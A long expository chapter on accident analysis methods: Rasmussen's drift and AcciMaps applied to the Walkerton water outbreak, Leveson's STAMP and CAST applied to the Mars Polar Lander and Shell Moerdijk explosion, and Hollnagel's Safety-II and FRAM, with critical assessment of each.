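Rasmussen pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Past the first, the company goes bankrupt. Past the second, staff have more work than they can accept, and past the third, the work is unsafe. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, which gives them many chances to find a cheaper or easier way and keep using it.

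People often can't see the boundary of safety because other people's actions can move it. A cook who leaves a pan on a low heat relies on the smoke alarm. If a flatmate has borrowed the alarm's battery, the same habit is much more dangerous, but nothing in the kitchen looks different. Rasmussen thought systems with several layers of defence tend to decay for this reason. When somebody weakens one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others still work.

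Like Reason, he used the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* as an example. Different people decided on the ship's design, the number of passengers, the loads on the lorries, the timetable and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently. Each was trying to save money in their own area, and none could see how the decisions would combine.

Rasmussen concluded that removing a "root cause" does little good, because some other event would very likely have triggered the accident later. This is plausible if the measure removes only the trigger, but not if it restores a defence. For example, a light on the ferry's bridge warning that the bow doors were open would have helped, whatever the reason they were open.

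He also cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence of drift. All four ended in disaster, so they can't show how many companies drifted without having an accident.

Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

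### Drawing the map

One of the earliest AcciMaps, in Rasmussen's 1997 paper, shows how a tanker lorry ended up in a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. Snow, a narrow road and another lorry blocking the way appear near the bottom. The haulage company's schedules, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy appear higher up. The map's six levels, which differ slightly from those in the table above, are government, regulators, local government, companies, people's actions and physical processes, and equipment and surroundings.

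Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, developed the method further. Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, in *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, found a variety of maps in that book but little guidance on how to draw one. Branford, Hopkins and Naikar (2009), in *Guidelines for ACCIMAP Analysis*, later supplied nine guidelines. In outline, an analyst works as follows:

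1. *State the outcome.* "Seven people died" and "2,300 people fell ill" may have different causes.
2. *Place the events and conditions on levels.* *Introduction to AcciMap* lists examples, such as technical failures among the physical events, and fatigue or misunderstandings among the conditions of the people involved.
3. *Link them by a stated causal test.* The analyst can require each arrow to pass the counterfactual test, or use a weaker test, which asks only whether one factor made the next more likely.
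4. *Check each arrow against the evidence.* The analyst removes arrows that fail and looks for missing steps.
5. *Derive recommendations.* The analyst looks for factors that somebody could change, and asks who could change them.

### The water at Walkerton

In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) presents the findings of a public inquiry that heard 114 witnesses, including the province's Premier.

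In late April a farmer spread manure near Well 5, a shallow well in cracked rock. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain fell, and bacteria from the manure got into the well. The town's water utility added chlorine there, but the bacteria overwhelmed it. Staff should have noticed this by measuring the chlorine residual, the amount left in the water after treatment. Frank Koebel, the foreman, checked the well on 13 and 14 May without measuring the residual and wrote false figures in the log.

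On 17 May a private laboratory told his brother Stan Koebel, the utility's general manager, that samples contained *E. coli*. Two days later local health officials investigating a wave of illness asked him about the water. He assured them it was fine and did not mention the results. On 21 May the officials told residents to boil their water.

O'Connor's findings can fill every level of an AcciMap. The italics in the table mark how sure he was of each link.

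| Level | Factor | Link to a lower level or the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Ontario's Cabinet approved large budget cuts in 1996 despite warnings about the risks | The cuts made it *less likely* that the Ministry of the Environment would find the problems at Walkerton |
| Regulator | The ministry never updated its 1979 approval of Well 5, although its files recorded the danger from surface water | Well 5 had no continuous monitors, which *would have* prevented the outbreak |
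| Local government | The commissioners who oversaw the utility received a worrying inspection report in 1998 and did nothing | If they had acted, the general manager would *possibly* have corrected his staff's practices |
| Company | The general manager hid the test results | The advice to boil water came two days late, which *probably* led to at least 300 to 400 illnesses |
| Actions and processes | The foreman did not measure the chlorine residual | Contaminated water reached homes undetected; daily measurements would *very likely* have made the outbreak much smaller |
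| Equipment and surroundings | The well was shallow, the rock was cracked and the rain was heavy | The rain carried bacteria from the manure into the well |

Some arrows in an AcciMap skip levels. In 1996 the province stopped testing water samples for towns, and private laboratories took over. The province did not legally require them to report bad results to health officials. Walkerton's laboratory reported only to the utility, so officials depended on Stan Koebel to tell them. Either a report from the laboratory or an honest answer from him would have produced a warning by 19 May. O'Connor's estimate of 300 to 400 avoidable illnesses therefore covers the same people in both cases, and adding the two figures would count them twice.

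Checking the arrows changes the picture in several places:

- *Well 7.* Stan Koebel let another well pump water without chlorine for more than four days. That looks like an obvious cause, but the bacteria came through Well 5. The arrow from Well 7 leads instead to his silence, because he hid the test results to keep officials from finding out about it.
- *Too little chlorine.* Staff routinely used less chlorine than the rules required. But the contamination was very likely heavy enough to overwhelm even the normal correct dose. Somebody, or an alarm, had to notice that the chlorine was gone.
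- *The manure.* Without it there would probably have been no outbreak, but the farmer had followed accepted good practice. A factor on an AcciMap need not be anybody's fault.
- *The outcome.* A warning on 19 May would have spared about 13 to 17 per cent of those who fell ill, but probably none of those who died. On this evidence, the missing reporting rule helps to explain the size of the outbreak but not the deaths.

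The map also helps identify both local and wider remedies. A continuous monitor would have protected Well 5. The ministry had begun to attach treatment and monitoring conditions to new approvals, but had no programme for adding them to old ones. Such a programme could have protected other old wells with the same weakness. This wider protection is the main practical reason to examine decisions made above the utility.

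### Did Walkerton drift?

Walkerton fits Rasmussen's theory of drift, but more in the provincial government than among the utility's staff. The staff had skipped most of their chlorine measurements for more than 20 years before the outbreak. Residents complained about the taste of chlorine, and staff often drank the untreated water and believed it was safe. The larger changes in the 1990s were in the province's oversight. The ministry lost more than 750 employees, over 30 per cent of its staff, and the government laboratories stopped testing. These changes removed checks on the utility's staff, who kept false records that hid how little protection remained.

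Woo and Vicente (2003), in *Sociotechnical systems, risk management, and public health*, used Rasmussen's framework to compare Walkerton with a 2001 drinking-water outbreak in North Battleford, another Canadian town, and concluded that both outbreaks resulted from interactions among all the levels. This is weak support for the framework, because an analyst with six rows to fill will tend to find something for each. O'Connor's conclusions are stronger evidence, since he reached them despite the provincial government's argument that Stan Koebel or the utility was solely responsible. But his mandate also included examining the effect of government policies.

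### Would another analyst draw the same map?

Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies from 2000 to 2015 that used AcciMaps, on subjects from aviation to outdoor recreation. Most kept the six levels, though some renamed them to suit settings such as hospitals. Researchers also added timelines, logic gates from fault trees, and possible remedies, or combined the method with the Swiss cheese model or Why-Because Analysis. One group merged many accidents involving young drivers into a single map.

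The maps contained between 7 and 71 causal factors, with an average of 38. Some were meant as overviews and others followed an accident minute by minute, so the range doesn't prove that analysts disagree. More worryingly, 15 of the 26 studies gave no details of how the researchers had drawn the map, so another analyst could not repeat their work to check it.

Kate Branford tested the method in her 2007 doctoral thesis. According to Waterson and colleagues, she found that AcciMap analyses do not always correctly identify an accident's causes or the best ways to prevent another accident. She developed a standard version that drew on existing ones (Igene, Johnson and Long, 2022). *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) still reported that little was known about the reliability of AcciMap and similar methods.

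Agreement between analysts is also hard to measure, because the result depends on the calculation. Suppose two analysts each put 38 factors on a map and have 25 in common. About two-thirds of each analyst's factors are on the other's map, but only 49 per cent of the 51 different factors (38 + 38 − 25) are on both. It also matters what they disagree about. If they differ only about the weather, they may still recommend the same changes, but probably not if they differ about the regulator.

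One proposed remedy is a shared list of factor types. Igene (2021), in *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio AcciMap Taxonomy*, argues that such a list for healthcare would improve both the reliability of Branford's version (how far analysts agree) and its validity (how far they are right). A shared list could well help analysts agree, but it would improve validity only if it covered the factors that mattered, since analysts using the same incomplete list could all miss the same cause.

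Waterson and colleagues, who all use AcciMaps themselves, suggest that this concern may be partly misplaced. They value the maps for helping people understand and discuss an accident, and accept that a method may have to give up some accuracy to stay simple and general. That defence is reasonable when people use a map for discussion, but poor when a government uses one to decide where to spend its safety budget.

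### How far up should an analyst go?

The evidence usually gets thinner towards the top of the map. At Walkerton, DNA tests matched bacteria from the farm with those that made people ill, but no test can show what a ministry with more money would have done. Suppose the budget cuts mattered only if four things would have happened without them: another inspection before May 2000, a proper look at Well 5's history, an order to install monitors, and their installation in time. If an analyst thinks each step 80 per cent likely, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is

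0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41 per cent.

In that case, the cuts would probably have made no difference through this chain of causes, even though each arrow on the map looks convincing. An analyst could avoid misleading readers by drawing doubtful arrows as dotted lines.

O'Connor had good reason to be cautious about this link. Ministry inspectors had visited Walkerton in 1991 and 1995, before the largest cuts, and had missed both the danger to Well 5 and the false records. Nobody had told them to look for either. The Walkerton Inquiry also suggested, tentatively, that the speed of the cuts may have been part of the reason the province handled the change to private laboratories so badly. Few analysts can question a Premier and two former ministers, as this inquiry did, so most will have even less evidence about government decisions.

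The method also has no rule for where to stop. The Cabinet's decision can be traced to an election in 1995, and the election to the reasons people voted as they did. An AcciMap usually ends at government because that is the top row of the diagram. Other investigators stop much lower. Ali (2004), in *A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario*, observes that official public health investigations tend to treat the social and political context of such disasters as outside their scope, while popular accounts focus on individuals and politicians and neglect ecological factors.

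The purpose of the analysis therefore has to determine the stop rule. An official who approves wells could stop at the ministry's neglect of its old approvals, which the official can correct. A legislator deciding whether to cut the ministry's budget again would need to trace the accident as far as the Cabinet and accept weaker evidence there.

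## How can an accident happen when nothing breaks?

Leveson used Rasmussen's view of safety as a problem of control to explain accidents in which every part works as designed. Her model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* dates to 2004. Two methods build on it: CAST, for analysing past accidents, and STPA, for finding hazards before an accident happens.

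### The Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander began its descent, and NASA never heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which oversaw the contractor, worked out the likeliest explanation. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* describes it step by step:

1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, but the jolt of unfolding usually set off a false signal, which lasted roughly 5 to 33 milliseconds.
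2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was always long enough.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensors passed.
4. The software still had the earlier touchdown on record, so it shut down the engines.
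5. The lander fell the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

Engineers knew that such sensors could mislead the software. The system requirements prohibited using the readings until the lander was close to the ground, but the software specification omitted this rule. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions. A component test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. When the programmers reviewed their code two weeks later, nobody mentioned it, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. A test of the whole lander in 1998 might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were miswired. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

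The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation remains unproven. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young said the descent engines almost certainly shut down early if the lander got as far as firing them.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident. She says the legs and the software both performed as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. JPL's board refers instead to software errors. Both descriptions are accurate, because the software met its own specification but not the requirements for the whole system. Under either one, Leveson's practical point holds that duplicate or more durable parts would not have helped. A second computer running the same program would have shut down the engines at the same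 moment, and a longer-lasting sensor would have given the same false signal.

### Safety and reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that meets its production schedule while leaking poison into a river is reliable but unsafe. A lift that stops at the slightest fault is unreliable, but its passengers are safe.

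Reliability and safety can also conflict. In Leveson's example, strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but if it does burst, the pressure inside will be higher and the damage worse. People can also be unreliable but safe, as when an operator prevents an accident by ignoring a procedure that does not suit the situation.

Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. This is true in general, but it is a poor reason to neglect reliability. A parachutist's safety, for example, depends almost entirely on whether the parachute opens. Her claim matters most in systems where software and many people share the work, because the requirements can be wrong even when every part meets them.

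### How a control loop works

STAMP describes safety in terms of control. A *safety constraint* is a limit that the system must not break, such as the requirement that a lander's engines keep firing until it is on the ground. A *controller* is the computer, person or organisation responsible for enforcing the constraint. It acts through *control actions*, such as a command to shut down the engines, and receives *feedback* about the results. Its *process model* is its picture of the state of the thing it controls, which for a person is what they believe that state to be.

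On the lander, the software was the controller. It sent commands to the engines, which slowed the descent, and received readings from the radar and leg sensors. It used these readings to update its process model, which determined the next command. The loop failed because the process model included a touchdown that had not happened, and the software was specified to shut down the engines after touchdown.

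Controllers have controllers above them. The programmers controlled what the software did, managers controlled the programmers' time, and NASA controlled the budget. Leveson calls these levels the safety control structure. It resembles Rasmussen's hierarchy, but she adds a second branch for the people who design and build the system, whom Rasmussen treated only as an input. The upper levels of the lander's control structure also had problems. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, managers at JPL believed that no cost increase was allowed. Engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin, worked 80 hours a week or more and still tested the software too little.

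### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe. The examples in the table all concern a computer that controls a train's doors.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a needed action | Smoke fills a carriage at a station and the computer does not open the doors |
| The controller gives an action that causes a hazard | The computer opens the doors while the train is moving |
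| The controller gives an action at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The computer gives the all-clear to depart before it has closed the doors |
| The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The motor stops before a door has latched, or keeps pressing it shut on a passenger's arm |

The kinds overlap, as with the lander's shutdown command at 40 metres, which was both hazardous and too early. The overlap does no harm, because the list is meant to keep an analyst from forgetting a possibility, and it is better to find one twice than to miss it.

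STPA uses the list at the design stage. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, identifies the hazards that could lead to them and draws the control structure. For each control action, the analyst then asks how it could be unsafe in each of the four ways and works out what could cause that.

Suppose the train's computer opens the doors only when its process model shows that the train has stopped, and the model relies on a wheel-speed sensor. On wet leaves, the brakes may lock the wheels while the train keeps sliding. The sensor correctly measures zero wheel speed, so the process model shows that the train has stopped, and the computer opens the doors while the train is still moving. An engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss this, but one using STPA would ask what could make the process model wrong, and might add a speed measurement that does not depend on the wheels.

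The method can also reveal conflicting constraints. Leveson points out that train doors must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. More reliable parts will not resolve that conflict, so the designers have to decide who may override the rule and when.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The blast and a spray of burning pellets hit two people working nearby. Debris landed as far as 800 metres away, and people 20 kilometres away could hear the explosion. Leveson's five-part *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* was done for a European Union exercise in 2016 and 2017, using the Dutch Safety Board's report.

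The analyst first gathers the facts, starting with the hazards and the constraints that should have prevented them. At Moerdijk, one hazard was an explosion or fire, and one constraint was that the chemicals had to stay under control at all times. The analyst then lists the events.

Staff had replaced the catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up the reaction, and were restarting the unit. They had to soak the pellets in liquid ethylbenzene, using a flow of nitrogen to help spread it, and then warm everything up. The nitrogen flow was too low and the ethylbenzene flow was unsteady, so some pellets stayed dry. As the liquid warmed, it began to react with the pellets and give off heat. Nothing carried the heat away from the dry patches, so the reaction sped up and produced gas.

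At 22:16 the liquid in a nearby vessel rose too high, and a safety device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but it also trapped the gas. Shortly before 22:48 the pressure rose from 7 bar to more than 93 within two minutes. The relief valves could not relieve the pressure quickly enough, and the reactor burst.

Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed before the reactor and the vessel gave way. Some doubt remains because the same device had closed the outlet earlier that evening and the outlet had reopened, but the Dutch investigators could not establish why there was no reset the second time. Leveson herself says somebody should examine the software closely.

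Leveson's model of the control structure included, from the bottom up, the chemical process, the computer that controlled it, the operators, the plant's safety and operations managers, Shell's central design and management departments, and the Dutch regulators. It also included the catalyst's manufacturer, which was outside this hierarchy. Leveson had to infer some of the responsibilities because the public report did not describe them. She argues that this matters little for the recommendations, since somebody should have had each responsibility.

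**Investigators ask why each controller's action made sense at the time.** At about 21:30, when the reactor was already becoming dangerous, the panel operator applied more heat because he or she thought the unit was warming too slowly. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, the reactor had too few sensors to reveal the hot spots, and the temperature alarm sounded only 23 seconds before the explosion. Shell's design book set a limit of 30°C an hour, but the work instructions left it out, so the operator, the team leader and an engineer had agreed on 50°C. Pressure and liquid levels had fluctuated during earlier restarts, so the alarms that evening seemed normal. Neither the operator nor the team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change, because it happened only once every three or four years.

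The analyst asks the same questions about the other controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe action or omission | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who configured the control computer | They automated normal production but not restarts | Shell assumed that operators could manage a restart by hand |
| Operators who wrote the work instructions | They left out the heating rate and the nitrogen flow | They could not follow the design book, and wanted to include only what seemed essential |
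| Safety managers | They did not test the new catalyst with ethylbenzene | A test in 1977, with an older catalyst, had shown no reaction |
| Catalyst manufacturer | It did not alert Shell to a change in the catalyst, beyond a new information sheet | The change was within the agreed specification |
| Dutch regulators | They did not notice the weaknesses | They had few resources, mainly checked procedures, and had recorded only one violation in about five years |

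At this stage the analyst looks for flaws that run across the structure, examining safety culture, communication, how the company stores and shares safety information, and changes over time. At Moerdijk, people at nearly every level of Shell falsely believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The company had changed the catalyst since 1977 without repeating the test under realistic conditions.

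Shell had also received warnings. In 2010 a plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, overheated by hundreds of degrees during a restart. The operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators attributed the event to a hydrogen leak. Moerdijk had its own runaway reaction in 1999. Neither event led anyone to question the assumption. Managers judged the plant's safety mainly by the number of leaks, which was falling, but they could not learn from a count of leaks that they were wrong about the chemistry.

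The instructions had also changed over time. Operators based the 2014 version on the 2011 version, which they had based on the 2007 version, and the heating rate and nitrogen flow were left out in the process. Nobody assessed the risk of omitting them, although Shell's own procedure for managing changes required it.

Leveson recommends changes at every level. Engineers should correct the reactor's design and give operators automated help during restarts. People who understand the hazards should review the work instructions. Managers should record the assumptions behind a safety analysis and retest them whenever something changes. Suppliers should point out changes clearly, and Shell should find better warning signs than the number of leaks.

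### What a chain of events would leave out

An accurate chain of events for Moerdijk could run from the low nitrogen flow to the dry pellets, the hot spots, the gas, the closed outlet and the explosion. An investigator who stopped there might recommend that operators maintain the design book's nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms an hour, about twice the flow that evening. But Shell calculated after the accident that the pellets needed about 1,700 kilograms an hour, so operators who followed the recommendation would have supplied little more than a quarter of the nitrogen required.

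The chain would also leave out why so many safeguards didn't help. They depended on the same false belief about ethylbenzene, much as the safeguards in the fuel depot depended on the same float. Because the designers thought a runaway was impossible, they chose relief valves that could not stop one. The safety managers left the heating phase out of their studies for the same reason, and the operators had no cause to watch for a runaway. Another review by people with the same belief would have added little protection.

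A more careful causal method could have included all of this. An analyst could put the outdated test into a Why-Because graph, and Leveson accepts that STAMP covers chains of events as a special case. The Dutch investigators had found most of the facts without CAST. The CAST analysis mainly added questions that they had not answered in their report. Shell's own safety report required experienced operators for a restart, so why did managers choose two people who had never done this one? Why did the unit have no emergency stop button? Had anyone studied whether a person could reliably control so many linked flows by hand? An investigator may learn much more by asking such questions while witnesses are still available than by asking them two years later.

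### Time and skill

An analysis on this scale takes a lot of work, and Leveson's runs to more than 50 pages even though she started from a finished investigation. She writes that she knows very little about chemical engineering, and she leaves the physical repairs to a qualified chemical engineer. An investigation so needs people who know the process as well as people who know the method, and a small firm with a minor accident may not have either.

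In Leveson's experience, techniques based on STAMP are more effective, less expensive and easier to use than older ones. She had to reconstruct Shell's control structure, but she says an investigator working at the time of the accident could easily have established it. That is persuasive, because a company can draw the structure once and reuse it. Leveson developed the method herself, so a company deciding whether to adopt it would want independent comparisons of cost.

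### Conflict and power

If an analyst describes managers as controllers with a faulty process model, a conflict over money can look like a misunderstanding, because a company, unlike a thermostat, has interests of its own. Better feedback will help a manager who does not know that a valve is unsafe, but not one who knows and prefers not to pay for a replacement.

Leveson replies that policies, shared values and an organisation's culture also control what people do, so by "control" she does not mean rigid command. An analyst using CAST looks for conflicting goals and pressure to produce. In her account of the Deepwater Horizon accident, Leveson refers to decisions based on profitability that led to poor maintenance of a critical safety device.

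The method allows for conflict, but the analyst has to identify it. In the Moerdijk analysis, cost appears almost entirely as questions, such as whether Shell had omitted automatic controls to save money. The public report gave Leveson little information about this. Conflict is also easier to miss because she asks investigators to presume that, apart from a few sociopaths, nobody deliberately does something they think will lead to an accident. That is a fair presumption about the panel operator, who was close to the danger, but it doesn't cover an executive who accepts a small risk to other people because the savings are certain.

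### Who draws the boundary?

In principle, CAST continues until the analyst understands all the contributors. No investigation can reach that point, so somebody still has to choose a stop rule. Leveson's diagram of Moerdijk goes up to the Dutch government and the European Union but leaves out Shell's shareholders and competitors, who might help explain pressure on costs.

Leveson concedes that the modeller's choice of relevant factors is mostly arbitrary and that the model's usefulness depends on it. About Moerdijk, she answers that if she assigned a task to the wrong department, a reader can move it to another box and keep the recommendation. This works for a misplaced task, but not for an influence missing from the diagram.

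She also says that in STAMP all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. This is empty as a statement about causes, because any accident would confirm it. It is more useful as an instruction to keep looking for weak controls after finding an error. As with the levels of an AcciMap, an analyst who examines every controller risks finding a fault in each.

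In the Moerdijk analysis, for example, Leveson lists the operators' failure to open an emergency pressure-relief valve as an unsafe control action. According to the Dutch report, opening it would most likely have made no difference. Leveson is not certain why, but thinks the pressure probably rose too fast. If the report is right, the omission fails the counterfactual test, but the weakness of the emergency system is still worth knowing about. An investigator could use CAST to collect possible weaknesses, then apply the counterfactual test to each to separate those that helped cause the explosion from those that might matter in another one.

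## Should safety work study what goes right?

Operators at Moerdijk had restarted the same unit before without an explosion. Leveson's analysis, like nearly every investigation, concentrates on the restart that went wrong. Erik Hollnagel thinks safety work should pay much more attention to what happens when things go right. He calls the usual approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. In his alternative, Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right.

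### The other 9,999 cases

If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, an organisation that studies only its failures ignores the other 9,999 cases (Hollnagel, 2017). *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (EUROCONTROL, 2022), a white paper that applies Hollnagel's ideas to air traffic control, gives the example of 2012, when there were 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, or one for every 500,000.

These ratios don't show how much anyone can learn from a success, and investigators may learn more from one crash than from thousands of uneventful landings. But successes allow a comparison. Suppose a laboratory labels 100,000 blood samples a year and mixes up ten of them, and in eight of those mix-ups the technician had skipped a second check of the label. To judge whether skipping the check matters, the laboratory needs to know how often technicians also skip it when nothing goes wrong.

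| | Technicians skip the check for 80% of correct samples | Technicians skip the check for 10% of correct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mix-ups without the check | 8 in 80,000, or 1 in 10,000 | 8 in about 10,000, or 1 in 1,250 |
| Mix-ups with the check | 2 in 20,000, or 1 in 10,000 | 2 in about 90,000, or 1 in 45,000 |
| Risk without the check | The same | About 36 times as high |

A manager who looked only at the mix-ups could not tell these situations apart, but one who also watched a few hundred ordinary samples could. Perrow makes this complaint about accident investigations, and it applies equally to research that looks only at successes, such as the studies of aircraft carriers.

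### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel also makes the stronger claim that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. No procedure can cover every condition, so people constantly adapt what they do. He distinguishes work-as-imagined, the job as managers and procedures describe it, from work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. Employees exploit the difference when they "work to rule" during a dispute, reducing output by following every written rule.

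Many adjustments involve what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Time spent preparing and checking is not available for doing the job, so nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, which exploded in 1988, maintenance supervisors were supposed to discuss their work permits with the lead operator at the end of a shift. The operators were busy with their own handover then, so the supervisors signed the permits and left them on a desk. Managers may accept such a shortcut for years because it saves time, then condemn it after an accident because it was not thorough.

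The Swedish hospital's informal routine for moving patients when beds ran short was another such adjustment. It helped staff care for more patients than the unit could hold, but it contributed to a death. Hollnagel's claim fits this case well, but it doesn't fit every accident. A crack in a metal part, for example, is not an adjustment, and EUROCONTROL accepts that failures and malfunctions explain some accidents.

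### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variations combine. In FRAM, a function is something people or machines do, and the analyst describes each one by six aspects. Suppose a school serves lunch to 300 children, a few of whom have food allergies. The office updates the allergy list, the cook prepares the special meals, and a server hands them out. The table describes the cook's function.

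| Aspect | Meaning | Preparing the special meals |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | Today's allergy list |
| Output | What it produces | Labelled meals |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The worktop is clean |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Ingredients and a kitchen assistant |
| Control | What guides it | Recipes and allergy rules |
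| Time | When it has to happen | Before lunch at noon |

The analyst then links the functions. The labelled meals are the cook's output and the server's input. The office's list is an input for the cook and a control for the server, who checks each child's name against it.

The next step is to describe how each function varies on ordinary days:

- *The office* sends the list late on one day in ten.
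- *The cook* works from yesterday's list when today's is late. This is harmless unless a child with an allergy has just joined the school, which happens on one day in 50.
- *The server* goes by faces instead of checking names when the queue is long, which happens on one day in five.

A new child gets the wrong meal only if all of this happens on the same day. If the variations were independent, the probability would be

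1/10 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/2,500,

or about once in 13 school years. But a new child also means more paperwork for the office and a slower queue. Suppose that the list is late on half of the days when such a child joins, and that the queue is long on half of those. The probability becomes

1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/200,

or about once a school year.

Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, because small variations in linked functions can reinforce one another, much as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go high. An analyst using FRAM usually describes the variations in words, without probabilities, and then looks for ways to monitor or reduce them. Forbidding the cook to use yesterday's list would make lunch late one day in ten, so it would be better for the office to phone the kitchen as soon as a child with an allergy enrols.

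The school lunch is a counterexample to EUROCONTROL's claim that cause and effect cannot explain outcomes that emerge in this way. The late list, the use of yesterday's list and the unchecked name each pass the counterfactual test, and a Why-Because graph could show them all. The white paper's better point is that the conditions behind an accident may be gone before anyone investigates. By the afternoon the kitchen has the right list and the queue has disappeared. An analyst who watches ordinary lunches can notice the links before any child falls ill.

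### Resilience engineering

FRAM belongs to resilience engineering, the study of how systems and the people in them adapt to disturbance and surprise. The field took shape in the 2000s, and Leveson edited one of its early books with Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods. Hollnagel names four abilities a resilient organisation needs. A hospital facing a flu epidemic, for example, has to *respond* by opening extra beds, *monitor* how quickly they fill, *learn* from the previous winter and *anticipate* that its own nurses will fall ill.

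*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), a critical review of the field, lists four meanings of "resilience" that Woods distinguished in 2015: recovery after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to its limits, and the ability to keep adapting as conditions change. Woods calls the third *graceful extensibility*, and its opposite is brittleness. For example, a hospital is brittle if it copes well until the last bed is full and then has nowhere to put the next patient. It would be more extensible if it had a ward in reserve and a list of staff who could open it.

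Spare capacity tends to disappear. According to what EUROCONTROL calls the law of stretched systems, organisations use every improvement to work harder or faster, until they are at full capacity again. If a hospital adds ten beds for emergencies, managers may soon fill them with patients having planned operations. Rasmussen expected the same to happen to any extra safety margin. Staff who adapt skilfully can make the problem worse by hiding it, since managers see a ward coping and conclude that it has enough beds.

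### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have tried several tools based on Safety-II. In *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published up to February 2023. They found 22 articles describing 16 tools, though five of the articles were not empirical. They left out FRAM because other reviews had covered it.

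The most studied tool was Learning from Excellence, in which staff report a colleague's good work and a team passes the report on to that person. Staff generally liked it. At one British children's intensive care unit, 93 per cent of survey respondents agreed that it could improve morale.

Most of the evidence consisted of opinions like these, and only three articles used objective measures:

- A British children's intensive care unit praised staff for good antibiotic practice, and its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 per cent.
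- A British acute medical unit reported fewer cardiac arrests after staff studied cases that had gone well.
- A Japanese hospital counted reports of incidents that had not affected patients.

Only the cardiac arrests directly measure harm to patients. Birkeli and colleagues rated the first two studies highly, but the results don't show whether the improvements came from studying success or whether any feedback on the same practices would have worked as well. A Swedish neonatal unit held short daily conversations about what had gone well and found no change in most measures of its safety culture.

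A later study, *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, observed how emergency department staff worked, identified the best practices and introduced them more widely. Staff readily adopted the changes, which shows that the changes suited them but not that fewer patients were misdiagnosed.

Supporters also argue that older methods have failed. *Learning does not just happen* reports that between 5 and 10 per cent of hospital patients suffer harm from their care, a rate that has held steady despite two decades of effort. The traditional methods may not work, or hospitals may apply them badly. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) blames piecemeal efforts and points out that anaesthetists have used standard safety engineering to reduce many common hazards of surgery.

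### Leveson's objections and Safety-III

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) had already attacked both sides of Hollnagel's contrast. She called Safety-I a straw man. Hollnagel wrote that usual practice assumes designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, but in 40 years of work she had never met an engineer who believed this.

She also denies that engineers act only after accidents. Four of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In 1966 the Department of Defense began requiring contractors to look for hazards during design. The Navy had been losing a submarine every two or three years in peacetime until the *Thresher* sank in 1963. It then set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent uncontrolled flooding, and lost no submarine in the programme over the next 57 years. Other improvements may have contributed, but the record is strong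 evidence for concentrating on a failure that must not happen.

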